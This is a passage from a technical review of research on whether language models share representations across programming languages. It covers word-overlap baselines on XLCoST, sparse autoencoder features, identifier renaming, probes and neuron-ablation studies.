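| Code | PHP 4.36, C++ 4.39, JavaScript 4.43 | 5 | 5.90 |
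| English description | Ruby 2.43, Python 3.23, JavaScript 4.31 | 5.5 | 3.23 |

Between programming languages, the best intermediate language is barely better than an average one, and which one is best depends on how much the researchers compress the vectors. Python does worse than every candidate except Rust. With English queries, however, Ruby ranks first and Python second at every level of compression, so Python is a good intermediate from English but not between other programming languages. The test forces the vectors through an intermediate language, so it cannot show that a model goes through one when it writes code.

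### A neutral space or an English one

These results could mean that the shared space is not specific to any language, and that English words appear in the lens because their output vectors happen to lie nearest to the concepts, as in the example with `range`. Alternatively, English and the most common programming languages may shape the space itself, so that a model represents code partly through the distinctions those languages make.

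The decoded words depend on the model's main training language. Wu and colleagues found that Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, passes through states closer to Chinese when it reads English. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a study of Japanese, the lens produced many Chinese tokens for Qwen-3, although this model also shifted to English at an earlier layer than the two models compared with it. English is therefore probably prominent largely because of its share of the training data. For BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages, the lens mostly produced symbols without clear meaning, but BLOOM's vectors for translated sentences were still closer together than those for unrelated ones. These results are consistent with a space that has no main language, but the lens is known to work badly on BLOOM.

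The ranking by closeness to English somewhat supports the second reading, because there is no obvious reason why Ruby would be closer to English than Java is in a neutral space. A neutral space that leans towards English would fit both sets of results. The evidence for a central programming language is much weaker, since it comes mainly from keyword counts, which favour languages with long keyword lists, and alignment scores, which favour languages with many relatives.

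Both readings are compatible with aligned surface statistics, since a model could place `range` and `until` near `..` simply because they occur in similar surroundings. Rust allows a more demanding test, because `0..10` stops before 10 while `0..=10` includes it. If the lens ranked `until` above `through` for the first and below it for the second, in otherwise identical loops, the decoded words would reflect a difference in what the program computes.

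## How much shared wording explains

The similarity scores, search results and decoded words could all arise simply because parallel programs contain the same words, as the two digit sums do. Much of the evidence so far comes from collections with a lot of surface overlap, and the better plain word matching does on those collections, the weaker that evidence is.

### What the GeeksforGeeks programs share

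Utpala and colleagues ran their code-to-code searches on XLCoST, whose GeeksforGeeks solutions keep the same variable names across languages. One of Zhu and colleagues' XLCoST examples finds the two numbers in a list whose sum is closest to zero. All seven versions name the function `minAbsSumPair` and run it on the numbers 1, 60, −10, 70, −80 and 85. Other problems are unlikely to use that name, so searching for it alone would find every translation.

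The solutions usually share their comments as well, in the same order. Zhu and colleagues used the comments to align the programs piece by piece, then deleted the comments. They also discarded programs whose numbers of comments differed by three or more, so the programs that differed most from the site's template were the most likely to be excluded.

Versions of a program can share names even when their methods differ. Another example tests whether a number is divisible by 3 by adding up its digits. The Python version extracts the digits with `% 10` in a `while` loop, while the C++, Java and PHP versions go through the characters of a string in a `for` loop. In all four, the function is named `check`, the sum is named `digitSum`, and the number tested is 1332.

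Zhu and colleagues also measured the overlap directly, by scoring an unchanged program as if it were the translation. They used BLEU, which rates from 0 to 100 how many word sequences a text shares with a reference translation. A C++ program scored 84 against its C version and a Java program 78 against its C# version, but Java scored only 31 against Python, and PHP 21. Some of this overlap doesn't help search, because unrelated Java and C# programs also share keywords and braces.

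### Searching by word counts

TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, is a standard search method that gives rare words more weight. It turns each program into a vector with one coordinate per word in the collection. The coordinate for word *w* in program *p* is

$$\text{tf}(w,p)\times\log\frac{N}{\text{df}(w)}$$

where tf is the number of times the word occurs in the program, *N* the number of programs in the collection and df the number of programs that contain the word. In a pool of 4,000 programs, a word that occurs in all of them has a weight of 0, and one that occurs in seven has a weight of about 6.3. The method then ranks programs by cosine similarity. It ignores word order, and it treats `total` and `sum` as unrelated.

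Yang, Meng and colleagues compared TF-IDF on XLCoST with averaged hidden states from the middle layers of two generative models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They also passed the hidden states through sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. The entries in the dictionary are called features. For a hidden state **h**, the value of feature *f* is

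$$z_f(\mathbf{h})=\begin{cases}\mathbf{w}_f\cdot\mathbf{h}+b_f & \text{if this exceeds the threshold }\theta_f\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where the weights, the offset and the threshold come from training. Gemma's hidden states have 3,584 coordinates. Its autoencoder has 131,072 features, of which about 114 are active for a typical token. Many of them respond to something that people can name, such as rounding operations.

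Yang and colleagues averaged the feature values over each program and gave rare features more weight, much as TF-IDF does with rare words. These are the averages over the seven query languages, with precision at 6 being the share of the first six results that are correct:

| Method | MRR | Precision at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Word TF-IDF | 0.468 | 0.745 |
| Gemma, hidden states | 0.454 | 0.680 |
| Gemma, main common direction removed | 0.452 | 0.678 |
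| Gemma, weighted features | 0.464 | 0.732 |
| Gemma, random dictionary with the same weighting | 0.417 | 0.627 |
| Llama, hidden states | 0.451 | 0.641 |
| Llama, main common direction removed | 0.447 | 0.648 |
| Llama, weighted features | 0.442 | 0.657 |
| BGE-M3 (trained retriever) | 0.438 | 0.671 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (trained retriever) | 0.440 | 0.684 |

Word matching does best on both measures, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the shared identifiers. Its lead over Gemma's weighted features is small, and is statistically clear for Java, C++, C# and JavaScript queries but not for Python, PHP or C. Word matching may have less of an advantage for Python and PHP because they shared comparatively little text with the other languages in the copying test. That doesn't explain the result for C, which is very close to C++.

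The random dictionary is a control with as many features as the real one and about as many active per token, but with random feature directions. Its lower score shows that Gemma's result depends on the features the autoencoder learned as well as on sparsity and rarity weighting. The benefit of the learned features varies by query language. With C++ queries they score 0.478 against 0.317 for the random dictionary, while with C# queries both score 0.479.

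Training for the task brought little advantage over counting words. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT on XLCoST, and its program-level scores average 46.3 out of 100 over the seven languages. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on ordinary text instead of code, averages 45.7 after fine-tuning. TF-IDF, which needs no training beyond counting the words in the pool, scores 46.8 on the same scale.

### Why the scores stop short of 0.5

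An MRR of 0.468 looks mediocre, but it is close to the maximum under XLCoST's scoring rules. A query usually has several correct answers in different languages, and Zhu and colleagues average the reciprocal ranks of all of them instead of using only the first. With *k* correct answers, a perfect ranking scores

$$\frac{1}{k}\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\dots+\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

which is 0.52 for four answers and 0.41 for six.

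The official pool also contains the query's own entry, which every method ranks first. If this is one of four correct entries, a method that finds none of the other three still scores about 0.25 and a perfect method scores 0.52, so good and bad methods score close together. Without the query's own entry, three correct entries remain and scores can range from nearly 0 to 0.61.

Yang and colleagues repeated the searches without the guaranteed correct result. For Java queries, the MRR of word matching rose from 0.485 to 0.558 and that of Gemma's hidden states from 0.466 to 0.528, which widened word matching's lead from 0.019 to 0.030. Precision at 6 fell because the first six results no longer included the guaranteed one. For word matching on Java queries, it dropped from 0.703 to 0.550. Scores on this measure are also limited by the number of correct answers, so a query with three cannot score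 above 0.5.

If the official scoring counts the free hit as one of the correct answers, Zhu and colleagues' counts of program pairs imply that a perfect method would average an MRR of about 0.48. In that case, word matching scores close to the maximum, and the hidden states score not much lower. This fits another result from Yang and colleagues, in which Gemma's weighted features put a correct program first for 99.5 per cent of queries.

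If word matching can solve a benchmark, high scores on it cannot show abstraction. This also applies to the gains from subspace removal, which Utpala and colleagues measured on the same programs. The success of word matching does not refute abstraction either, because a model that followed exactly what each program computes could hardly score higher than one that matched shared names such as `minAbsSumPair`.

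### Tasks with less text in common

Separating the two explanations requires tasks in which matching items share fewer words. Yang and colleagues tested several, although none involves programs. One matches Chinese terms about conferences to English terms from a different ontology, which is a structured vocabulary for a field. Others match mathematical statements in the proof checker Lean to the same statements in two others, Metamath and HOL Light. The researchers removed names, comments and proofs from the statements. In the table, text matching means the best of several methods that compare words or character strings, and all scores are MRRs.

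| Task | Text matching | Gemma, hidden states | Gemma, weighted features | Llama, hidden states | Llama, weighted features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English terms | 0.230 | 0.650 | 0.754 | 0.659 | 0.787 |
| Lean to Metamath | 0.615 | 0.210 | 0.661 | 0.646 | 0.787 |
| Lean to HOL Light | 0.741 | 0.539 | 0.898 | 0.603 | 0.906 |

On the Chinese terms, both models far outperform text matching, so their hidden states must reflect more than shared spelling. For example, the Chinese term for "fee" shares no words with its counterpart, "fee for conference". Gemma's hidden states rank the counterpart 13th, and its weighted features rank it first, mostly because of a feature for fees and payments.

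This rules out shared spelling as the whole explanation, but similar patterns of word use in the two languages could still explain the result. The Chinese and English words for "fee" occur in similar contexts, and sometimes in translations of the same text, which could be enough to give them similar vectors. Recognising that two words mean the same thing is also much easier than recognising that two programs compute the same function.

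Lean and Metamath look very different. For example, Metamath writes the number 22 as `; 2 2`. Text matching still scores 0.615 because function names such as `cos` appear in both, while Gemma's hidden states score only 0.210. The hidden states do contain information that identifies the statements, since the weighted features come from them and score 0.661. Without the weighting, a feature labelled "mathematical or programming notation" was among the five largest contributions in 99 per cent of the correct matches across ten tasks. Raw hidden states seem to be similar mostly because the texts are formal notation.

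Gemma's weighted features beat text matching on Metamath by only 0.046, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.002 to 0.090. Llama's hidden states lack the weakness of Gemma's, and its weighted features beat text matching by 0.172. On HOL Light, both models' weighted features lead by about 0.16. For formal mathematics, the models therefore contain information about a statement's identity that text matching misses. The models may have memorized some of this information, because the parallel statements have been public since 2021.

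Yang and colleagues had a language model sort the labels of the features that contributed most to each match. For matches between Java programs and their translations, it classed 51 per cent of the labels as concepts, 35 per cent as notation and 11 per cent as particular words or scripts. These figures do not show whether the code models match concepts or words, because a feature labelled "greatest common divisor" would count as a concept even if it responded only to the token `gcd`.

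### Replacing the names

A more direct test is to replace the names in a program and measure how much performance drops. *CLARC* (2026), a benchmark for searching C and C++ code, includes two versions with replaced names, one using neutral placeholders and the other using random names. Even the best models, such as Voyage-code-3, lost much of their accuracy on both. They did somewhat better with the placeholders, possibly because these still distinguished variables from functions.

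*CLARC* concludes that current search models depend heavily on names and much less on what the code does. When names were no longer descriptive, performance fell most for functions that call helper functions, and the definitions of those helpers became essential. Some of this loss was unavoidable, because nobody could tell what a helper does without a descriptive name or a definition.

Masking identifiers does not remove all surface overlap. *Scientific Code Search at Scale* (2026) masks them because its queries are themselves identifiers, which a keyword search could find in the code. It argues that masking forces systems to understand a program's structure and behaviour, but systems can still match keywords, operators and constants.

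Clone detectors have the same weakness to varying degrees. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) tested detectors on BigCloneBench, a collection of Java clones, before and after edits that preserve a program's behaviour, such as renaming identifiers and rewriting expressions.

| Detector | Input | F1 before edits | F1 after edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toma | Tokens | 94.2 | 0.1 |
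| CodeBERT | Tokens | 94.0 | 78.5 |
| ASTNN | Syntax tree | 95.9 | 88.6 |
| DSFM | Syntax tree | 96.5 | 53.5 |

Choosing the best possible threshold after the edits raised Toma's score only to 16.7 and CodeBERT's to 79.0, so a poorly placed threshold explains little of the loss. In one case, renaming the identifiers in a single program made a detector miss every clone pair it had previously found for that program. In another, rewriting expressions instead made two detectors accept more pairs of programs that solve different problems.

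The detectors that use syntax trees are not consistently more robust, since DSFM lost far more than CodeBERT. The table combines several kinds of edit, so it doesn't show how much of each loss came from renaming.

These results are only indirect evidence about comparisons between languages. Identifier names may matter more in those comparisons, because a Python function and its Java translation share less punctuation and fewer keywords than two Java functions do. To measure this, researchers would have to rename the identifiers in one function of each Python–Java pair and repeat the search.

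### Programs by different authors

Independently written programs also share less wording, without any artificial edits. *Bridging the Programming Language Gap* uses a clone benchmark of 88,568 contest programs for 1,380 problems from Google Code Jam and AtCoder. Two programs in different languages count as clones if they solve the same problem and as non-clones otherwise. However, contestants solving the same problem read the same statement, so they may adopt its symbols and have to print the messages it asks for. Unrelated problems also tend to differ in subject matter, which makes non-clones easier to reject than a nearly correct solution to the same problem would be.

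Sun and colleagues also used contest solutions for their cross-language searches. Running TF-IDF on the same programs would show how much the words from the problem statements contribute to the search results.

Researchers can also choose equivalent programs without relying on wording or problem labels. In *SLACC*, Mathew, Parnin and Stolee (2020) ran pieces of Java and Python code on the same inputs and grouped those that returned the same outputs. The cross-language groups had a precision of 94.1 per cent. Because the grouping ignores names, pairs from these groups would be good for testing embeddings, although two functions that agree on every input tried may still differ on another.

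### A test worked by hand

A small test can separate names from behaviour. The query is a Python function for the greatest common divisor of two numbers:

```python
def gcd(a, b):
    while b != 0:
        r = a % b
        a = b
        b = r
    return a
```

For 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, and the function returns 6. The first Java candidate computes the same thing under new names:

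```java
static int f(int x, int y) {
    while (y != 0) {
        int t = x % y;
        x = y;
        y = t;
    }
    return x;
}
```

The second keeps the names but swaps the last two assignments in the loop:

```java
static int gcd(int a, int b) {
    while (b != 0) {
        int r = a % b;
        b = r;
        a = b;
    }
    return a;
}
```

Because of the swap, `a` receives the remainder instead of the old value of `b`. For 48 and 18, both variables become 12 and then 0, so the function returns 0. It returns 0 whenever the second number is not 0.

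Word matching gets this pair wrong. Take the names, keywords and numbers in each program, ignore the punctuation, and count every word equally. In the query, `a` occurs four times, `b` five times, `r` twice, and `def`, `gcd`, `while`, `return` and `0` once each. The squared length of its vector is 16 + 25 + 4 + 5 = 50. Each Java function also has four occurrences of `int` and one of `static`, but no `def`, which gives a squared length of 66. The dot product with the query is 49 for the Java function with matching names. For the renamed function it is 3, from `while`, `return` and `0`. The cosines are therefore

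$$\frac{49}{\sqrt{50\times 66}}\approx 0.85\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{3}{\sqrt{50\times 66}}\approx 0.05$$

and word matching strongly prefers the function that gives the wrong answer. TF-IDF would make the preference even stronger, because the three words shared with the renamed function occur in so many programs that they count for little.

Two more candidates complete the test: a faithful Java translation that keeps the names, and a renamed version with the swapped assignments.

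| Java candidate | Result for 48 and 18 | Cosine from word counts |
|---|---|---|
| Same names, same function | 6 | 0.85 |
| New names, same function | 6 | 0.05 |
| Same names, different function | 0 | 0.85 |
| New names, different function | 0 | 0.05 |

For any model, let *c*₁ to *c*₄ be the cosines between the Python query and these four candidates, in order. The effects of names and of behaviour are then

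$$\text{names}=\frac{(c_1-c_2)+(c_3-c_4)}{2},\qquad \text{behaviour}=\frac{(c_1-c_3)+(c_2-c_4)}{2}$$

For word counts, the effect of names is 0.80 and the effect of behaviour is 0. An embedding that depended only on the function a program computes would show no effect of names and a positive effect of behaviour. All four candidates are in Java and have the same number of words, so neither language nor length can explain a difference between them.

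An effect of behaviour on the embedding doesn't by itself show abstraction, because hidden states also depend on word order. The test therefore needs edits that change the order but not the result, such as writing `0 != b` for `b != 0`. If these edits move the embedding as far as behaviour-changing edits of similar size, the model is probably responding to word order. One function is weak evidence either way, so the comparison should cover many functions and several kinds of edit.

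### Meaning in the model or in the probe

Probes can test for more specific information, such as the value a function returns for 48 and 18. If a probe predicts this value from a hidden state, the model may have computed it. But the hidden state may instead record only the words and their order, and the probe may have learned to work out the value from them.

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, designed an intervention to separate these explanations. They trained a language model on programs that move a robot around a grid. They trained probes on the model's hidden states to predict where the robot was and which way it faced partway through a program. For comparison, they changed the meanings of the commands, so that "turn left" could make the robot turn right, and worked out the robot's new path. They then trained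 new probes to predict this path from the same hidden states.

A probe that interpreted the commands by itself should learn the new meanings about as easily as the original ones. The probes did better with the original meanings, which suggests that the model itself represented part of what the programs do. Shared wording cannot explain the difference, because the program texts and hidden states were the same in both conditions.

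The same approach would work for Python and Java, since it changes only what the probe has to predict. For instance, one probe could predict the results of short arithmetic functions, and another the results they would give if `+` and `*` swapped meanings. The two sets of results would have to be equally hard to compute from the text, or one probe might do better because its task is easier.

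## Switching off neurons tied to one language

Ablation can test whether a model uses the information that cosine similarities, decoded words and probes reveal in its hidden states. If setting some neurons to zero makes the model's Go programs worse but not its Python programs, those neurons help it write Go but aren't needed for Python.

If a model used separate neurons for individual languages and for the content they share, removing some neurons would damage only one language, while removing others would damage all of them. Kargaran et al. and Yin et al. looked for such neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Both tried the same selection method but reached different conclusions about it.

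### What a neuron adds

Besides attention, each layer contains a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's hidden state separately. In Llama models it computes

$$\text{FFN}(\mathbf{h})=\sum_j a_j\,(\mathbf{v}_j\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{o}_j,\qquad a_j=\phi(\mathbf{w}_j\cdot\mathbf{h})$$

where **h** is the hidden state after attention and the other vectors come from training. The function φ leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns negative ones into values near zero. Each term of the sum is one neuron, and *a*ⱼ is its activation. Setting the activation to zero deletes the whole term, so the neuron no longer adds its vector **o**ⱼ to the hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 of these neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in total.

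A neuron tied to Go might activate when the model is about to declare a new variable and add a vector that makes Go's `:=` more likely. With that neuron switched off, the model might write `=` instead, and the program would not compile.

Ablation can understate or overstate a neuron's importance. If two neurons do the same job, removing one changes little, even though the model normally uses both. A neuron whose activation is about 5 for every program carries no information about the program, but removing it may still harm the model's performance because later layers have learned to work with that constant.

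Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* that zero is not necessarily a neuron's "off" value. When they set Llama 3.1's Vietnamese neurons to zero, its share of exact answers on a Vietnamese question-answering test fell from 41 to 32 per cent. When they instead set each neuron to a value from the low end of its usual range, the share fell to 10 per cent.

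### Selecting neurons by how often they are active

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced language activation probability entropy (LAPE) for human languages. For each neuron *n* and language *z*, they measure the share of tokens on which the activation is above zero. They then divide these shares by their sum and compute the entropy of the result:

$$p_n^z=P(a_n>0\mid z),\qquad q_n^z=\frac{p_n^z}{\sum_{z'}p_n^{z'}},\qquad \text{LAPE}(n)=-\sum_z q_n^z\log q_n^z$$

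A neuron that is active on 60 per cent of Python tokens and 3 per cent each of Java and Go tokens has an entropy of 0.37. If it were equally active in all three languages, its entropy would be log 3, or about 1.10. The method selects the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy. It also requires a minimum activation probability, because a neuron active on only 0.6, 0.03 and 0.03 per cent of tokens would also have an entropy of 0.37.

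A neuron can count as "language-specific" here even if it responds to more than one language. A neuron that is equally active in C and C++, and silent elsewhere, has an entropy of 0.69, which is low in a comparison of twelve languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that LAPE can count such a neuron as specific to each of the languages that share it. The result also depends on which languages the researcher compares, a limitation that Mondal and colleagues note. For example, a neuron that responds to semicolons looks specific to Java when the other languages are Python and Go, but not when C, C++ and C# are included.

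When Tang and colleagues switched off the neurons tied to Chinese in the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, GPT-4's average rating of the model's Chinese answers fell from 4.30 to 2.46 on a scale of 1 to 10. Switching off random neurons lowered it only to 4.18.

### Selecting neurons by their effect on the loss

LAPE takes no account of how strong an activation is or whether it affects the output. Yin and colleagues also object that programming languages share constructs such as `for` loops, as well as variable names and operators, which can distort the entropy. Their alternative is the Programming Language Specialization (PLS) score:

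$$\text{PLS}(n,z)=\operatorname*{avg}_{s\,\in\,D_z}\left(|a_n(s)|\cdot\left|\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}(s)}{\partial a_n(s)}\right|\right)$$

Here *D*ᵤ is a set of programs in language *z* (written *u* in the subscript). The loss is high when the model gives the correct tokens a low probability, and the gradient measures how much the loss changes per unit of activation. If a neuron has an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0.2, setting its activation to zero should change the loss by roughly 0.6. This estimate is reliable only for small changes, and setting an activation to zero may be a large one. Taking absolute values also discards the sign, so a neuron that makes predictions worse can score as high as one that improves them.

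A neuron counts as language-specific if its highest score is at least 1.5 times its second-highest. Yin and colleagues then rank the neurons by their highest score and keep the top 1 per cent. A neuron with a score of 0.6 for Python and 0.4 for JavaScript just meets the 1.5 ratio, so a "Python neuron" may matter two thirds as much for JavaScript as for Python.

The rule compares raw scores, so it favours languages that produce large activations or gradients throughout the model. Yin and colleagues say this is why they found 4,656 Python neurons in Llama and only 315 Go neurons. Dividing each score by the average for its language would correct for this bias.

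### Effects on perplexity

Kargaran and colleagues applied LAPE to eleven programming languages and English, using up to 50,000 GitHub files or Wikipedia articles for each. They switched off about 400 neurons per language and measured the change in perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones.

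| Neurons removed | Rise in own language, Llama 3.1 8B | Largest rise in another language, Llama 3.1 8B | Rise in own language, CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 1.00 | 0.16 (Rust) | 0.09 |
| PHP | 0.64 | 0.26 (Python) | 0.06 |
| English | 0.58 | 0.13 (JavaScript) | 0.19 |
| JavaScript | 0.46 | 0.08 (PHP) | 0.15 |
| Ruby | 0.46 | 0.27 (Python) | 0.04 |
| C | 0.43 | 0.20 (C++) | 0.01 |
| Python | 0.40 | 0.21 (Ruby) | 0.07 |
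| Rust | 0.35 | 0.27 (Go) | 0.04 |
| C++ | 0.23 | 0.32 (C) | 0.01 |
| C# | 0.17 | 0.11 (Go) | 0.00 |
| HTML | 0.10 | 0.09 (JavaScript) | 0.01 |
| Java | 0.07 | 0.09 (JavaScript) | 0.00 |

In Llama 3.1, removing the neurons tied to a language damages that language more than any other in ten of the twelve cases. The exceptions are C++, whose neurons matter more for C, and Java, whose neurons matter slightly more for JavaScript. When Kargaran and colleagues removed more neurons, up to about 15,000 per language, the gap between the intended language and the others widened in most cases. It stayed smaller for C#, Java, C++ and HTML.

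They attribute the weak results for C# and Java to shared neurons, since these two languages also align best with the others in Llama 3.1. The selection method may contribute, because it takes the same number of neurons for every language and so accepts weaker candidates for a language with few distinctive ones. The perplexity increases are also absolute, so the same proportional damage looks smaller in a language whose code is more predictable. Java's perplexity hardly changed after any of the removals, which fits this explanation too.

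In CodeLlama, only the English neurons had an effect clearly confined to their own language. Removing more than 12,500 neurons sometimes harmed performance in other languages more than in the intended one. Kargaran and colleagues suggest that CodeLlama's programming languages share most of their neurons because its later training concentrated on code. But more sharing did not bring closer alignment, since Llama 3.1 had the higher MEXA score for every pair of languages. The number of separable neurons therefore does not reliably indicate how similar a model's vectors for parallel programs are.

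The neurons that LAPE selected were mostly in the first five layers, with a smaller cluster around layers 18 to 22. Those selected for only one language were mostly in the last three layers, 29 to 31. This makes sense if the top layers turn a more general state into the tokens of a particular language. The middle layers can still carry information about the language despite having few language-specific neurons, because each layer adds to the hidden state it receives, and what the first layers add can persist.

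### Effects on writing programs

Yin and colleagues tested whether a model could still solve the 164 problems of HumanEval-X after they switched off neurons tied to one language. A problem counts as solved if at least one of three attempts passes all the tests. They first used LAPE to choose the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, but in this test, removing the neurons chosen for a language did not specifically impair that language. Removing the Java neurons raised the Java score from 49.39 to 51.51 per cent. Removing the Go neurons lowered the Go score by less than one point and the C++ score by almost seven.

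The PLS neurons did much more damage to the intended language:

| Model | Language | Neurons removed | Solved before (%) | After removing PLS neurons (%) | After removing random neurons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | C++ | 2,290 | 47.56 | 6.71 | 31.10 |
| | Java | 1,008 | 49.39 | 27.44 | 51.22 |
| | Python | 4,656 | 46.34 | 7.93 | 37.80 |
| | Go | 315 | 34.76 | 4.27 | 32.93 |
| | JavaScript | 1,148 | 40.85 | 23.17 | 40.24 |
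| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | C++ | 1,931 | 79.27 | 40.24 | 73.17 |
| | Java | 1,809 | 76.83 | 40.24 | 71.95 |
| | Python | 9,400 | 76.83 | 43.90 | 54.88 |
| | Go | 6,110 | 71.34 | 4.27 | 57.98 |
| | JavaScript | 1,463 | 98.17 | 79.87 | 94.51 |

The Go result in Llama is the clearest. With 315 neurons switched off, about 0.02 per cent of the total, the model solves 7 Go problems instead of 57. It solves only three fewer Python problems, a drop from 46.34 to 44.51 per cent, and its Java score does not change. The model therefore depends on these neurons for Go but hardly at all for Python.

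The model may still be able to solve the problems even if its Go programs fail when these neurons are switched off. If the neurons supply a piece of syntax that nearly every Go program needs, most programs would fail to compile without them, however good the algorithm. Sorting the failures into compile errors and wrong answers would help distinguish lost syntax from lost problem-solving ability. If nearly all were compile errors, the neurons would seem to be part of a language component in the narrow sense of syntax.

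Other neurons were less selective. In Llama, removing the Python neurons cut the JavaScript score by 77.6 per cent, from 40.85 to 9.15, while removing as many random neurons cut it by 8.9 per cent. Removing the Python neurons that LAPE identified also harmed JavaScript more than any other language, so the link between the two languages does not depend on the PLS rule. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, however, removing the Python neurons lowered the JavaScript score only from 98.17 to 96.95 per cent. Python and JavaScript evidently share important neurons in Llama but not in Qwen, so the similarity of the two languages cannot fully explain the overlap.

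The link between C++ and Java is more consistent. Removing the C++ neurons cut the Java score by 35.8 per cent in Llama and 23.8 per cent in Qwen, while removing the Java neurons cut the C++ score by less than 10 per cent in both models.

### Noise in the random controls

In the random controls, removing more neurons does not always lower the score more. In Llama, removing 2,290 random neurons cut the C++ score by 34.6 per cent, but removing 4,656 cut it by only 23.1 per cent. Removing 1,008 cut it by 24.3 per cent, and removing 1,148 cut it by 5.1 per cent. Which neurons are sampled seems to matter more than how many are removed. Averaging over many random samples would give a more dependable comparison.

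Small increases or decreases in the number of problems solved mean little. Removing Llama's JavaScript neurons let it solve six more Python problems, which Yin and colleagues read as a sign of inhibition or competition between the two languages. But removing 315 randomly chosen neurons let it solve seven more Java problems.

Switching off random neurons did less harm in several studies of human languages. It had a small effect in Tang and colleagues' ratings, and *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) found a negligible effect on perplexity. One possible reason is that Yin and colleagues also zero neurons in the attention layers, whereas the original LAPE considers only the feed-forward network. Another is that a program has to pass every test, so a few wrong tokens are enough to make it fail.

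### How perplexity and generation can disagree

One study measured perplexity, and the other had the model write programs. For perplexity, the model predicts each token of an existing file from the correct preceding text, so one error does not affect later predictions. When it writes a program, it predicts each token from its own earlier output, so one error can affect the rest of the program.

A small rise in perplexity can accompany a large drop in how often a model generates a correct program. Suppose a program has 200 tokens and only one acceptable choice for each. A model that picks the right token with probability 0.999 completes the program 82 per cent of the time. At 0.995, it succeeds 37 per cent of the time, although perplexity has risen only from 1.001 to 1.005.

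Perplexity can also rise while the model's programs still pass their tests. If the probability of the right token falls from 0.9 to 0.6, its perplexity rises from 1.11 to 1.67, but it remains the most likely token. Perplexity also depends on the wording of comments and the choice of names, which tests don't measure. Removing neurons that raise the probability of common Java names could therefore increase perplexity on GitHub files without breaking any programs.

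In experiments on human languages, the effect of switching off neurons depends on the task. Mondal and colleagues found that zeroing LAPE neurons raised perplexity without a matching fall in task scores. This fits their classification test, where Llama 3.1's accuracy in Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu fell by at most 1.5 points. But it fits their question-answering test less well, since exact answers fell from 38 to 23 per cent in Hindi and from 56 to 33 per cent in Chinese. Zeroing these neurons apparently does less harm to a model's ability to choose one of three labels than to its ability to write an answer.

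In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) compared LAPE with a method that, like PLS, estimates each neuron's contribution to the output. Removing LAPE's Vietnamese neurons from the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 barely changed accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test, from 37.2 to 38.3 per cent. Removing the neurons chosen by contribution lowered it to 22.3 per cent, about the level of guessing, but also lowered accuracy on an English test from 45.8 to 35.2 per cent. In human languages as in code, removing neurons chosen by contribution does more damage, but it can also affect other languages.

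Differences in set-up may also explain part of the disagreement about LAPE. Kargaran and colleagues compared twelve languages and removed about 400 neurons for each, while Yin and colleagues compared five and removed between 1,260 and 2,752 for each. The percentages Yin and colleagues report imply a total of about 1.37 million neurons, three times as many as Llama's feed-forward networks contain under LAPE's definition of a neuron. If they also applied LAPE to the extra neurons, its rule would make less sense for them, because many of their values do not pass through a function like φ, so zero has no special meaning.

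### Training only the selected neurons

Yin and colleagues also used the PLS scores to decide which parts of Llama to train further. They compared this with LoRA, a common method that trains small matrices added to the model. After training on Python, the model solved 46 per cent of the Python problems in another benchmark with their method, against 42 per cent with LoRA and 36 per cent before training. Across the five languages, training on one lowered scores in the others by an average of 2.6 per cent, against 7.0 per cent with LoRA. After training on JavaScript, LoRA had the higher JavaScript score, at 52 per cent against 44.

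All the scores are multiples of 2 per cent, which suggests that each language had about 50 problems and that the difference in Python was two problems. The smaller loss in other languages may simply be because the method trained fewer parameters (0.03 to 0.48 per cent) than LoRA (0.53 per cent). Training an equal number of random neurons would test whether the choice of neurons matters. When Mondal and colleagues did this for human languages, random neurons worked about as well as language-specific ones.

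### Neurons that every language needs

Yin and colleagues also removed neurons that were highly active in all five programming languages, which made up less than 1 per cent of each model's total (12,087 in Llama and 27,086 in Qwen). Neither model could then solve a single problem in any language. Yin and colleagues conclude that these "language-agnostic" neurons encode universal programming constructs.

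A score of zero everywhere is weak evidence for that, because many kinds of damage would produce it. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons cut Llama's scores by 54 to 77 per cent and Qwen's by 49 to 69 per cent. The selected neurons clearly matter more than random ones, but the models may need them to produce any text at all. Neurons that track word order, or that supply a constant that later layers rely on, would also be active in every programming language.

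HumanEval-X adds to the problem because its prompts describe the task in English. A model that could no longer read English would fail in every programming language, even if its knowledge of programming were intact. Testing the damaged model on English questions would help. If it could still answer them, the neurons that were switched off would be specific to code in some way. Kargaran and colleagues did include English in their study, and found that removing English neurons had little effect on code. But they selected neurons that are active mainly in English, so their result doesn't apply to the neurons that all programming languages use.

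Both studies selected neurons by language alone, so even neurons used for code but not English might handle brackets, indentation or the copying of variable names. To find neurons tied to what a program computes, researchers would have to select them by function. They could look for neurons whose removal breaks digit sums in Python, Java and Go but leaves digit products intact in all three.

Such neurons may not exist individually, even if the model represents functions abstractly. Yin and colleagues caution that one neuron can serve several unrelated purposes, so its label may be incomplete. For example, a neuron might help with both Go's `:=` and something in French, but a comparison of five programming languages would reveal only its role in Go. A model can also spread one piece of information over many neurons that each contribute a little to many other things.

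## Changing function and language independently by steering

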